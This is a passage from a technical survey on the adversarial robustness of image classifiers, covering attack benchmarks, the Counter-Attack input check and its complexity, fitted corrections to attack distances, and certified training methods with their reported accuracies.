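Let $A_i$ be the area under the accuracy curve of attack $i$ and $A^*$ the area under the curve of the best distances. Both areas run from radius zero to $\varepsilon_0$, the smallest radius at which the best distances leave no image correctly classified. With $\rho$ for clean accuracy, the local optimality of the attack is

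$$\xi_i=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_i}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A^*}.$$

The product $\rho\,\varepsilon_0$ is the area under the curve of an attack that never succeeds. The score is therefore the area that the attack being scored removes, divided by the area that all the attacks together remove. It is 1 for an attack that matches the best distance on every image, and 0 for one that never succeeds within $\varepsilon_0$. Global optimality is the average of this score over several networks.

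For example, the five invented images from the first section have exact distances of 0.02, 0.05, 0.11, 0.15 and 0.30, and attack distances of 0.021, 0.12, 0.115, 0.16 and 0.31. With the exact distances as reference, $\varepsilon_0$ is 0.30, the area under the exact curve is 0.126 and the area under the attack's curve up to 0.30 is 0.1432. The score is $(0.3-0.1432)/(0.3-0.126)$, or 90%, although the attack's mean distance is 15% larger than the exact mean.

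An attack can therefore score high and still have a sizeable error in distance. The score also depends heavily on the most robust image, which sets $\varepsilon_0$. If the fifth image had an exact distance of 0.60 and an attack distance of 0.61, the score would rise to 96%, even though the attack did no better on the other four.

### What the rankings found

In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the inventors' own code. Of these implementations, 33 work under the L∞ norm. Each attack could use up to 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. Most ran with their default settings. Attacks that need a fixed radius split this budget among ten radii. AttackBench records the nearest adversarial example seen during a run, even if the program returns a worse one.

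There were five CIFAR10 networks: one undefended, one with certified training, one with adversarial training meant to generalise to unseen attacks, one that masks its gradients and one with adversarial training on augmented data. The table shows the L∞ scores, in percent, for some of the implementations.

| Attack and source | Undefended | Certified | Unseen attacks | Masked gradients | Augmented data | Average |
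|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted APGD, original | 99.5 | 97.6 | 96.2 | 94.7 | 99.8 | 97.6 |
| APGD, original | 99.0 | 97.8 | 99.0 | 93.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Basic iterative, Foolbox | 98.4 | 95.1 | 98.3 | 83.5 | 98.0 | 94.7 |
| PGD, AdvLib | 96.9 | 94.2 | 97.3 | 81.9 | 95.9 | 93.2 |
| FAB, AdvLib | 97.7 | 96.6 | 98.4 | 0.6 | 98.4 | 78.3 |
| APGD, ART | 93.2 | 62.0 | 92.6 | 76.0 | 63.5 | 77.5 |
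| DeepFool, Foolbox | 67.0 | 79.5 | 27.0 | 0.9 | 59.7 | 46.8 |
| Brendel-Bethge, Foolbox | 3.9 | 39.3 | 90.7 | 6.6 | 19.3 | 32.0 |

The two versions of APGD, which make up half of AutoAttack, perform best. This is good evidence for using them on large CIFAR10 networks, especially as they stay above 93% on the network with masked gradients. FAB averages 78.3%, but it is nearly as good as APGD on four of the networks and almost useless on the fifth.

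DeepFool and Brendel-Bethge are at the bottom of this table, although they were among the most valuable attacks in UG100. DeepFool was the best single attack on UG100's CIFAR10 networks, which are small and shallow enough for its linear approximation to work well. Brendel-Bethge succeeded on nearly every image in UG100, but in AttackBench it found an adversarial example, at any distance, for only 42.9% of images. On the undefended network it averaged 751 forward passes and only 17 backward passes, so most runs apparently never found a starting image. An attack's rank therefore depends on the network, settings and budget.

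The implementation of an attack can matter more than the choice of attack. The original version of APGD averaged 97.5% under L∞, while the version in ART, a widely used library, averaged 77.5%. Under L1 the gap was wider, about 91% against 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to ART's default of starting from five random points instead of one, which uses up the budget before the attack can try smaller radii. They also found programming errors that made some attacks crash. An evaluator who picks a poor implementation could easily overestimate robustness, even with a sound method.

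*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) presents the same results as a warning to anyone who relies on ready-made attacks, and describes a public leaderboard to which others can add new attacks. It covers the same 102 implementations and nine networks, four of them trained on larger photographs, so it does not independently confirm the rankings.

### When the reference is itself an attack

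A benchmark without exact distances can't detect an error that all its attacks share. In the example with five images, suppose the best attack in the benchmark had found the second image's adversarial example only at 0.10, instead of at the exact distance of 0.05. The example attack's score would rise from 90% to 96% because the reference got worse.

UG100's results show roughly how much of an attack's error this could hide. On MNIST, PGD alone overestimated the exact distance by 10.98%. The shortest distance from the full pool was itself 4.09% too long, so PGD's error measured against it would appear to be only about 6.6%. On CIFAR10, DeepFool's error would shrink from 6.11% to about 3.8%. AttackBench's reference uses many more implementations than UG100 has attacks, which should bring it closer to the exact distance, but many of those implementations are versions of the same few methods.

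A pool's results also don't show how far they are from the optimum. As Marro and Lombardi enlarged their strong MNIST pool from one attack to five, the overestimate fell from 10.98% to 7.99%, 4.71%, 4.36% and 4.09%. The sixth and seventh attacks made no visible difference. Without the solver's results, the pool would seem to have reached the true distances, but it still overestimated them by 4% on average and by almost 9% on one network.

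AttackBench's scores are probably most misleading for networks that mask their gradients, because the benchmark includes only attacks that use gradients. The masked network in AttackBench uses the defence by Xiao and colleagues, against which random search did about 12 points better than any of the gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack. On such a network, a score of 95% means that an attack does nearly as well as the best gradient attacks, but all of these may find perturbations much larger than the smallest adversarial one.

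In 2025, Cinà and colleagues described their reference, the lowest of the attack curves, as the best-known lower bound on robustness. However, it is an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy, and a new attack can lower it at any time. The leaderboard then recalculates every score, so an older attack's score can fall even though its results have not changed. Scores from different dates are therefore comparable only if the reference stayed the same.

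## Using a corrected attack distance in place of a proof

Marro and Lombardi compiled UG100 to find out whether attacks could replace part of verification. They propose Counter-Attack, which uses attack distances to protect a network while it is in use.

### Checking each image as it arrives

Counter-Attack runs an attack on every image that somebody submits. If the attack can change the network's answer within a chosen radius $\varepsilon$, the system flags the image. Otherwise it returns the answer. With $a(x)$ for the distance that the attack reaches and $\star$ for a flag, the output is

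$$F(x)=\begin{cases}f(x) & \text{if } a(x)>\varepsilon\\ \star & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The system can reject flagged images or pass them to a person or to a slower, more robust model.

A submitted image may already be an adversarial example, and the system never sees the original. This doesn't matter if the attack is exact, so that $a(x)=d^*(x)$ for every image. Suppose somebody changes $x$ into $x'$, with $\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon$ and $f(x')\ne f(x)$. Then $x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x'$ and has a different label, so $d^*(x')\le\varepsilon$ and the system flags $x'$. The attack doesn't have to recover $x$, since any differently labelled image within $\varepsilon$ of $x'$ will do. The solver by Tjeng and colleagues can serve as the exact attack if it has enough time for every image.

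The guarantee is Theorem 4.1, but the inequality is reversed in print. Marro and Lombardi's published version states that attacks "with radius greater than or equal to" $\varepsilon$ fail. A one-pixel network is a counterexample. Suppose it answers 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards, and let $\varepsilon=0.1$. Starting at 0.45, an attacker who can move the pixel by 0.1 reaches 0.55 at most, and the system flags everything from 0.5 to 0.55. An attacker who can move it by 0.3 can reach 0.75, which is far enough from the boundary to pass unflagged with the changed answer.

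The theorem should read "less than or equal to". The proof in the paper's appendix covers changes of up to $\varepsilon$, and a later theorem about attacks beyond $\varepsilon$ would make no sense if all such attacks failed. A corollary about other norms has the same error. When corrected, it means that an L∞ check at radius $\varepsilon$ also covers L2 changes of up to $\varepsilon$, and that an L2 check covers L∞ changes of up to $\varepsilon/\sqrt n$ for images with $n$ pixel values.

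### The price of the guarantee

If an original image passes the check, any perturbed image within $2\varepsilon$ of it is either rejected or given the same label. When $x$ and $x'$ both pass and lie within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, the point halfway between them is within $\varepsilon$ of both, so it must have the same label as each of them. Tramèr (2021) proves this for robust classifiers in general in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, and also notes that the check rejects every clean image that has an adversarial example within $\varepsilon$, so the system's clean accuracy falls to the network's robust accuracy.

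The top CIFAR10 network in RobustBench has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. If a solver could handle a network of that size, an exact check at 8/255 would flag correctly classified images amounting to at least 18% of the test set. At most 75.28% of the test images would pass the check and be classified correctly, and those would be protected out to 16/255.

An attacker can also cause flags on purpose. If an image's nearest adversarial example is between $\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$ away, moving the image halfway towards it keeps the label but puts the image within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary. This counts as a failed attack under the guarantee, but it may still be a problem for whoever has to review the flagged images.

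Tramèr also proves a converse, that anyone with a detector that works out to $2\varepsilon$ can build a classifier that is robust out to $\varepsilon$. When the detector rejects an image, the classifier searches within $\varepsilon$ of it for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. The search is usually too slow to use, but the result can still be used to check whether a claim about a detector is plausible. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. Adding a detector to a network therefore does not avoid the difficulty of making the network robust.

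### Checks that are not exact

With a heuristic attack, every flag is still correct, but an image that passes may be non-robust. A proven lower bound on the distance guarantees that every image that passes is robust, but it also produces some false alarms. A system can combine the two by running the attack first, running the verifier only where the attack fails, and flagging whatever remains undecided. Every image that passes is then guaranteed to be robust, though some of the undecided images are false alarms.

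In *Asymmetries in Adversarial Settings*, an earlier thesis on the same method, Marro suggests developing attacks whose distance is never more than a fixed multiple of the exact distance. If $a(x)\le\alpha\,d^*(x)$ on every image, then $a(x)/\alpha$ is a proven lower bound, and a check that uses it never passes a non-robust image. For ReLU networks in general, though, such an attack can't be fast, because $a(x)/\alpha$ would always be at least $1/\alpha$ of the exact distance, and Li and colleagues note that no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee a constant fraction of that distance unless P = NP.

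If the defender uses a heuristic attack without such a guarantee, an attacker can look for an altered image on which it performs badly and submit that one. Marro lists five other defences that run an attack on each incoming image, two of which had already been broken. Those defences look for a side effect that their designers expect adversarial examples to have, such as an unusual response to noise. Counter-Attack measures robustness itself, which is a sounder basis only if the measurement is accurate on the images an attacker would choose.

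### A harder problem than NP

Marro and Lombardi also compare how hard it is to defend a network and to attack it. They use the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains questions of the form "is there a choice of A such that, for every choice of B, some quickly checkable condition holds?" Questions in NP have only the "is there" part. Most complexity theorists believe that Σ₂ᵖ is larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

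Two problems about robustness are complete for Σ₂ᵖ, meaning that they belong to the class and are at least as hard as anything else in it:

- Robust training: is there an allowed setting of the weights such that no change within $\varepsilon$ alters the network's answer at a given image?
- Attacking exact Counter-Attack at a radius $\varepsilon'>\varepsilon$: is there an image within $\varepsilon'$ that has a different label and keeps that label under every further change within $\varepsilon$?

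Finding an adversarial example for an undefended network is only NP-complete, so in the worst case training a robust network is harder than attacking it. Counter-Attack reverses this, because running the exact check takes one search for an adversarial example, while fooling it beyond its radius is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

The proof for training starts from a logic formula with two groups of variables. The problem is to decide whether some setting of the first group makes the formula false for every setting of the second. Marro and Lombardi turn the first group into the network's weights and the second into pixels. The starting image is grey, with every pixel at 0.5, and the radius is 0.5, so an attacker can reach every setting of the pixels. The network outputs 0 on the grey image and the value of the formula elsewhere. It is robust exactly when its weights make the formula false for all pixel settings.

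Trained networks may not resemble this construction. The proof allows only weights of 0 and 1 and does not require accuracy. The training problem would be trivial without a restriction on the weights, because a network with all its weights at zero gives every image the same label. Marro and Lombardi cite the theorem as a reason why attackers keep breaking new defences. The theorem may partly explain this, but weak testing is a simpler explanation for many of those failures.

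The result for Counter-Attack also offers weaker protection than it may seem to. If the usual conjectures hold, it implies that no fast method fools the check in every case, but an attacker needs to succeed only on the network at hand. Marro and Lombardi expect the check to be easy to fool when $\varepsilon'$ is much larger than $\varepsilon$. At a large enough radius, an attacker can use any clean image from another class that passes the check.

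The theorem covers only the exact check. If the attack inside Counter-Attack runs in polynomial time, so does the whole system. Marro and Lombardi also show that attacking any polynomial-time classifier is in NP, since the attacker can test a candidate image by running the classifier on it. The version that is fast enough to use therefore loses the complexity advantage. Marro's thesis states that the harder class also applies when Counter-Attack uses a polynomial-time attack, but its proof treats the attack's distance as exact.

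### Fitting the correction

The fast version replaces the attack's distance with a corrected one and flags an image if

$$\alpha_1\,a(x)+\alpha_0\le\varepsilon.$$

Fitting $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_0$ requires a set of images with known exact distances. Ordinary least squares would place the line through the middle of the data, and a few very poor attack results could shift it. Marro and Lombardi use quantile regression, which lets the user decide what share $\tau$ of the exact distances should fall below the line. It minimises

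$$\sum_i \rho_\tau\big(d^*(x_i)-\alpha_1a(x_i)-\alpha_0\big),\qquad \rho_\tau(u)=\max\big(\tau u,\,(\tau-1)u\big).$$

At $\tau=0.01$, the loss penalizes overestimating an exact distance 99 times as heavily as underestimating it by the same amount. The line therefore lies low enough that only about 1% of the exact distances fall below it.

Take an invented line, $0.92\,a(x)-0.001$, and three invented images at a radius of 0.1.

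| Image | Exact distance | Attack distance | Corrected distance | Check without correction | Check with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.097 | Wrongly passes | Rightly flags |
| G | 0.103 | 0.105 | 0.096 | Rightly passes | Wrongly flags |
| H | 0.095 | 0.115 | 0.105 | Wrongly passes | Wrongly passes |

The correction catches image F, causes a false alarm on G and misses H, where the attack did unusually badly. At a fixed radius, the correction only moves the threshold. With this line, the system flags every image whose attack distance is at most $0.101/0.92\approx0.110$, which is the same as testing the uncorrected distance against 0.110 instead of 0.1.

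Overestimating the distance is more dangerous than underestimating it, because an overestimate can let a non-robust image through. An underestimate can cause a false alarm, which wastes time or gets a robust image rejected. A cautious user therefore wants a low quantile, such as 1%. The 99% line overestimates nearly every distance, so it rarely causes false alarms, but the uncorrected attack distance never causes them, because it is never shorter than the exact distance.

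### How well the fitted lines held

Marro and Lombardi tested the lines by five-fold cross-validation. For each network, they fitted the line on four fifths of the images and counted how many exact distances in the remaining fifth fell below it, repeating this until each fifth had served as the test. The table gives the average share of distances below the line for some of the networks, with the attack pools from the previous section.

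| Network and training | Attack pool | 1% line (%) | 50% line (%) | 99% line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A, ordinary | Strong | 0.99 | 49.93 | 95.60 |
| MNIST A, adversarial | Strong | 1.11 | 50.25 | 89.84 |
| MNIST C, adversarial | Strong | 1.05 | 49.87 | 99.00 |
| CIFAR10 A, adversarial | Strong | 1.05 | 49.86 | 98.90 |
| CIFAR10 A, ReLU | Strong | 0.97 | 49.93 | 97.66 |
| CIFAR10 A, ReLU | Balanced | 4.14 | 50.37 | 94.62 |

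The 50% line was accurate for all 18 networks and both pools, with shares between 49.80% and 50.37%, but a check based on it would still overestimate about half of the distances. The 1% line matters most for safety, and it was also close with the strong pool, with shares between 0.91% and 1.22%. The largest error in the table is for the 99% line on MNIST A with adversarial training, where the share was 89.84%. The line was too low for about 10% of images instead of 1%, so the extra errors could cause false alarms but not let non-robust images through.

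The one large error in the dangerous direction, too many overestimates, occurred for the balanced pool on CIFAR10 A with ReLU training. The line meant to overestimate 1% of distances overestimated 4.14%, and this share varied widely between the five parts.

Extreme quantiles need more data because few images lie beyond them. For MNIST A with adversarial training, the solver finished about 2,230 images, so each part had about 446. Only four or five of those should fall below a 1% line, and the count could easily be zero or nine by chance. About 223 should fall below the 50% line, where chance would rarely change the count by more than a tenth. Testing a 0.1% line as precisely as a 1% line would take about ten times as many images.

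Chance can't explain the 89.84%, however, because about 45 images in each part were above the line, when only four or five should have been. A more likely cause is that the attacks were often almost exactly right on this network, so many images lie very close to the line and a tiny shift moves many of them across it. The miss on CIFAR10 A fits this explanation, since the balanced pool overestimated distances there by only 0.18% on average. On MNIST C with adversarial training, where the attacks were least accurate, the shares of images on each side of the lines were almost exactly as intended. Some of the misses may therefore be by very small distances, but Marro and Lombardi report only the number of errors, not their size.

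All these shares leave out the images that the solver could not finish, on which the attacks probably did worse. They also come from randomly chosen test images, whereas an attacker can run the same attacks on thousands of altered images and submit the one with the most overestimated distance. A 1% error rate on random images is a poor guide to how often such an attacker would succeed. Counter-Attack has to measure the distance correctly on altered images, but UG100 has exact distances only for unaltered ones. Marro accepts that a fitted correction has no theoretical guarantee, but argues that having to search for an image with an overestimated distance at least makes the attacker do more work.

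### Using a correction elsewhere

A line fitted on one network can fail on another because the attacks' errors differ. Dividing attack distances by 1.0151 is the right average correction for MNIST A with ordinary training, but on MNIST C with adversarial training, the strong pool overestimates by 8.76%. If the same correction is used there, an image with an exact distance of 0.095 and a typical attack distance of 0.1033 gets a corrected distance of 0.1018 and passes a check at 0.1, although it is not robust at that radius.

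Changing the attack causes the same problem, even if only its settings change, as with the Brendel-Bethge attack on CIFAR10. New kinds of images can also change the errors, as a later section discusses. Each change requires a new fit, which the *UG100 Dataset* (2022) makes possible for its own networks because it includes every attack's distances and the solver's bounds.

To use the method on another network, the user first needs exact distances for some images. It therefore suits networks that are small enough for a solver but would take too long to solve for every image. The method saves a lot of time on these networks, since the balanced pool took less than a second per image and network. It can't be fitted to a large CIFAR10 network because there are no exact distances for one.

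The logit margin, the gap between the two highest logits, is another substitute for the distance. It takes a single pass through the network and works on larger networks, but it has only been compared with attacks. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) prove that a threshold on this margin can perfectly separate robust from non-robust images at every radius if and only if the margin and the distance put all images in the same order. On most of the adversarially trained networks they tested, the two orders were similar, with a rank correlation of up to 0.86, at which the margin would still put about 7% of image pairs in the wrong order. On two CIFAR10 networks, the correlation was much weaker, and catching 95% of the non-robust images meant also flagging a very large share of the robust ones.

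Ngnawé and colleagues took their reference distances from FAB, the minimal-norm attack in AutoAttack. As a check, they compared the accuracy implied by those distances at 8/255 with accuracy under the full AutoAttack, and on CIFAR10 the two differed by 1.3 points on average. The attacks agree well, but both accuracy figures could be too high on the same images. Like a fitted correction, the margin is also weak against an attacker who chooses the input, because the attacker can search for an altered image with a wrong label and a large margin.

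## Training networks whose robustness can be proved

Certified training changes the network so that a verifier can prove its robustness in a reasonable time. This is useful because corrected attack distances come with no guarantee, and a solver can compute exact distances only for small networks.

### Why adversarially trained networks resist proof

Mao and colleagues adversarially trained networks for the four usual L∞ settings on MNIST and CIFAR10, once with PGD and once with EDAC, a newer method. The networks have seven layers and more than 10 million parameters. In every setting, as in the MNIST case from the first section, the verifier certified none of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are too few to establish that certified accuracy is close to zero, because a verifier that could certify a quarter of all images would still fail on all of ten random images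 about 6% of the time. But certified accuracy is almost certainly far below the networks' accuracy under attack, which is 72.41% for the PGD network at 2/255.

The loss in adversarial training depends on the network's output at one perturbed image at a time. It therefore does not penalize large weights that cancel each other, as in the two-neuron example used earlier to compare verifiers, even though such weights make a network harder to verify. Adversarial training also leaves more unstable ReLUs than certified training does. Mao and colleagues estimated their number by sampling 50 random perturbations per image and counting the neurons that switched on or off. On MNIST at radius 0.1, training with interval bounds left about a third as many as the adversarial training method EDAC.

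Size matters too. The exact solver by Tjeng and colleagues could handle most images for adversarially trained MNIST networks with a few thousand ReLUs.

### Interval bounds as a training loss

Ideally, training would minimise the worst loss anywhere within the radius. Nobody can compute that quickly, but two quantities bracket it:

$$L(x_{\mathrm{adv}},y)\;\le\;\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(x',y)\;\le\;L_{\mathrm{IBP}}=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{-\underline m_j}\Big)$$

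Adversarial training minimises the left side, which is the loss at an adversarial example that PGD found. On the right, $\underline m_j$ is the lower bound on the margin over class $j$ that interval bounds give for the whole region. Computing these bounds layer by layer is called interval bound propagation (IBP), and IBP training minimises the right side.

In the two-neuron network, for example, if both outgoing weights have the same size $w$, then $y=0.5+w\,h_1-w\,h_2$. The output is 0.5 for any $w$, but the interval lower bound is $0.5-w$. At $w=1$ this bound is $-0.5$, which is too low to certify the network. IBP training shrinks $w$, and once $w$ drops below 0.5, intervals alone certify the network.

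Shrinking $w$ does not reduce accuracy here because the two neurons contribute nothing to the output. In a real network, the weights that widen the intervals also help distinguish the classes. On CIFAR10, the seven-layer network classifies 91.27% of clean images correctly after ordinary training, but only 48.51% after IBP training for radius 8/255.

IBP training is unstable if it uses the full radius from the start, so the radius is increased gradually from zero. For a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR10, this takes 120 passes through the training images. In 2021, Shi and colleagues made the process shorter and more reliable by choosing starting weights that let the intervals grow at a constant rate from layer to layer, adding a penalty that controls which ReLUs are active, and placing batch normalisation before every ReLU. All the later methods below use these changes. A step of IBP training takes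 about twice as long as an ordinary training step.

### Losses between the attack and the bound

CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the final margins. In the two-neuron example, the best linear bound is 0 instead of $-0.5$, so the loss is closer to its true worst-case value. The original version gradually moves back to interval bounds as the radius grows. A training step takes about four times as long as an ordinary one.

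SABR still uses interval bounds, but on a smaller region. It first runs PGD, then computes the IBP loss on a box of radius $\lambda\varepsilon$ around the point that PGD found, shifting the box if necessary to keep it within the original region. With a box of radius 0.4 around $x=0.6$, both neurons in the example lie between 0.2 and 1, and the bound is $-0.3$. For CIFAR10, Mao and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 at $\varepsilon=2/255$ and 0.7 at $\varepsilon=8/255$.

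The SABR loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because the box leaves out most of the region. The certificates are still valid, because the verifier checks the full region after training and its proof does not depend on how the weights were obtained.

TAPS splits the network into two parts. It uses interval arithmetic to propagate the input region through the first part, which gives a box containing all possible hidden values. PGD then searches that box for the values that most increase the loss after the second part. The box is too large, which overestimates the worst-case loss, but the search can miss the worst values, which underestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel. A variant, STAPS, starts from SABR's small box.

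MTL-IBP simply mixes the two sides of the bracket:

$$L_{\mathrm{MTL}}=(1-\alpha)\,L(x_{\mathrm{adv}},y)+\alpha\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$$

Mao and colleagues used $\alpha=0.01$ at 2/255 and $\alpha=0.5$ at 8/255, so the bound has little weight at the smaller radius. A closely related method, CC-IBP, mixes the margins instead and computes the loss from the mixture. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) calls such losses expressive because one parameter moves them continuously from pure adversarial training to pure IBP training. That paper's method, CC-DIST, adds an adversarially trained teacher network of the same design. A penalty keeps the last hidden layer of the network being trained close to the teacher's.

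AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, also uses a teacher, but matches its output probabilities:

$$L_{\mathrm{AD}}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_t(x)\,\|\,P_s(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\big)+\alpha\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$$

$P_t(x)$ contains the teacher's class probabilities for the clean image, and $P_s(x_{\mathrm{adv}})$ contains the student's for the perturbed one. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far apart they are and is zero when they agree. With ordinary labels, the adversarial loss keeps falling as the correct class's logit rises, so training keeps pushing the logits apart. A teacher's probabilities give the logits a finite gap to match. If the teacher gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 20%, the student matches that ratio when its logits for the two classes differ by $\log 3\approx1.1$. Melis and colleagues suggest that the method works because of this smoother target.

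The teacher's robustness may matter less than expected. In a test on CIFAR10 at 8/255, using a teacher without adversarial training lowered certified accuracy by only about half a point, to 35.37%. CC-IBP without a teacher reached 34.80%, so some of the gain probably comes from the softer labels alone.

### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Linear bounds are at least as tight as interval bounds when a verifier uses them well, yet for years training with tighter bounds produced worse networks. Mao and colleagues summarise two kinds of explanation for this.

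Lee and colleagues found that tighter bounds make the loss a less smooth function of the weights, and Jovanović and colleagues found that they make it discontinuous and more sensitive to small changes. For example, a common rule for linear bounds sets a neuron's lower slope to 0 if most of its input range is negative and to 1 if most of it is positive. A tiny change in a weight can switch the slope and make the bound jump, and gradient descent works poorly on functions with jumps. Interval bounds avoid this problem because they change continuously with the weights.

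The other explanation is that IBP training changes the network until the interval bounds are nearly tight, so their looseness on an ordinary network doesn't matter much. An earlier study by Mao and others measured this as propagation tightness, roughly the width of the best possible bounds divided by the width of the interval bounds. IBP training brings this ratio close to 1, while training with other bounds does not.

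Tight intervals have a price, though, since they require strong constraints on the weights. In the CTBENCH networks trained for small radii, certified accuracy was higher the lower the propagation tightness was, and the best networks had a tightness near zero. At large radii there was no clear pattern. The same trade-off appears in what each verifier can certify on CIFAR10 at 2/255, according to Mao and colleagues:

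| Training loss | Certified by intervals (%) | With linear bounds (%) | With branch and bound (%) | Attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 | 56.10 |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92 | 54.86 | 57.11 | 57.28 |
| TAPS | 28.22 | 50.14 | 61.27 | 62.62 |
| SABR | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 | 65.56 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 | 67.69 |

Networks on which interval bounds certify fewer images turn out to be more robust when checked with a stronger verifier. The newer losses constrain the network less and rely on branch and bound to compensate for the looser interval bounds. Branch and bound took about 75 hours for the MTL-IBP network.

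Recent tuning results suggest that looser bounds are better only at large radii. When Kaulen and colleagues retuned each method, CROWN-IBP reached 60.94% certified accuracy at 2/255, five points more than plain IBP, and also had higher clean accuracy. At 8/255 its certified accuracy was about one point below IBP's, and the settings that certified the most images ended training with almost no weight on the linear bounds. This fits the first explanation, because a larger radius makes more ReLUs unstable and so gives linear bounds more places to jump. It doesn't exclude the second, since strong constraints on the network's weights may be unavoidable at large radii.

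### What CTBENCH changed

Before CTBENCH, papers usually copied their competitors' results from earlier publications, even when the verifier, time limit and tuning effort differed. Some also reported the best of three training runs. Mao and colleagues put all the methods into one code base, used the same network design and verifier with comparable training schedules, and tuned every method, including the older ones.

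CTBENCH also corrected errors in batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's input using its mean and spread over the current batch of images. Some earlier programs used different statistics for the attack and the clean loss, so a single training step involved two slightly different networks. Some also calculated the statistics from parts of a batch when the whole batch did not fit into memory. CTBENCH sets the statistics once per full batch.

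Networks trained with the published settings often overfitted, so Mao and colleagues searched for a stronger penalty on the absolute size of the weights. For IBP at 2/255, the penalty raised certified accuracy from 55.45% to 55.99%. At 8/255, even a small penalty lowered it by almost a percentage point, and the final network for that perturbation size uses none.

For IBP on MNIST with perturbations of up to 0.3, certified accuracy rose from the published 93.10% to 93.80%. The old settings gave 93.18% in the corrected code, so most of the gain came from tuning. Mao and colleagues caution that the effects of tuning and of correcting the code can't be fully separated, because the corrected code also makes new settings possible.

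When IBP was trained as carefully as the newer methods, much of their lead disappeared at the larger radii. The best newer method's lead over IBP fell from 0.52 to 0.15 points on MNIST at 0.3. On CIFAR10, it fell from 0.47 to 0.13 points at 8/255, but only from 10.39 to 8.42 points at 2/255. The newer losses therefore improve substantially on IBP, a method from 2018, at small radii but very little at large ones.

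### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent. Unmarked rows for IBP to MTL-IBP come from Mao and colleagues. "Retuned" rows come from Kaulen and colleagues, who ran 300 automated trials per method and setting to look for the best trade-offs between the two accuracies. They list two configurations, and the table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy. The last three rows come from the comparison by Melis and colleagues, who took the figures for CC-DIST and SortNet from the original papers. SortNet dates from 2022 and is the only network here that doesn't use ReLUs.

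| Method | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR10, 2/255 | CIFAR10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.54 / 93.80 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 |
| IBP, retuned | 98.52 / 94.00 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.48 / 93.90 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 |
| CROWN-IBP, retuned | 97.94 / 93.25 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| SABR | 98.66 / 93.68 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 |
| SABR, retuned | 98.75 / 93.55 | 80.15 / 64.44 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
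| TAPS | 98.56 / 93.95 | 74.44 / 61.27 | 49.96 / 35.25 |
| STAPS | 98.74 / 93.64 | 77.05 / 64.21 | 51.49 / 35.11 |
| MTL-IBP | 98.74 / 93.90 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 98.66 / 93.73 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| CC-DIST | – | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 |
| AD-CERT | 98.85 / 93.98 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 |
| SortNet | 98.46 / 93.40 | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 |

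The rows do not all use the same verifier, but this probably matters little. When Mao and colleagues ran two leading verifiers on one CIFAR10 network at 2/255, the results differed on only 15 of 10,000 images. A more serious problem is that Mao and colleagues used the test images to choose their settings, as did Kaulen and colleagues. A later section covers how much this inflates the figures and whether the small leads are significant.

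On MNIST, retuned IBP certifies only two more images out of 10,000 than AD-CERT. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that interval-based methods have probably reached their limit on this dataset.

At 2/255, AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy, but CC-DIST is 0.48 points behind and its clean accuracy is 2.34 points higher. Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT leads CC-DIST by 5.40 points when both are trained under identical conditions. CC-DIST's certified accuracy in that comparison was 59.80%, almost five points below De Palma's published figure, so most of the 5.40-point lead comes from CC-DIST scoring lower when it was rerun.

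Networks trained for the same radius can differ a lot in how they balance clean and certified accuracy. Another retuned SABR configuration at 2/255 has 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, which is 1.81 points higher in clean accuracy and 0.33 points lower in certified accuracy than the one in the table. Many users would accept that trade, but a ranking by certified accuracy alone would put this configuration lower.

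At 8/255, nearly all the ReLU networks certify between 34% and 36% of images, and they tend to fail on the same ones. Of the 10,000 test images, 5,206 were not certified for any of the six networks that Mao and colleagues compared. If the networks failed independently, that number would be about 766. SortNet, a different kind of network, certifies 4.55 percentage points more than AD-CERT and has higher clean accuracy, so the plateau is specific to ReLU networks trained with intervals and doesn't show that the remaining images are too hard to certify.

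### Networks with bounded sensitivity

SortNet needs no search for a proof because its design limits how fast its outputs can change. A function $g$ has Lipschitz constant $K$ if $|g(x')-g(x)|\le K\|x'-x\|$ for all inputs. If the margin over class $j$ has constant $K_j$, it can't reach zero before the image has moved by $m_j(x)/K_j$, so the network is robust at every distance below

$$r(x)=\min_{j\ne y}\frac{m_j(x)}{K_j}.$$

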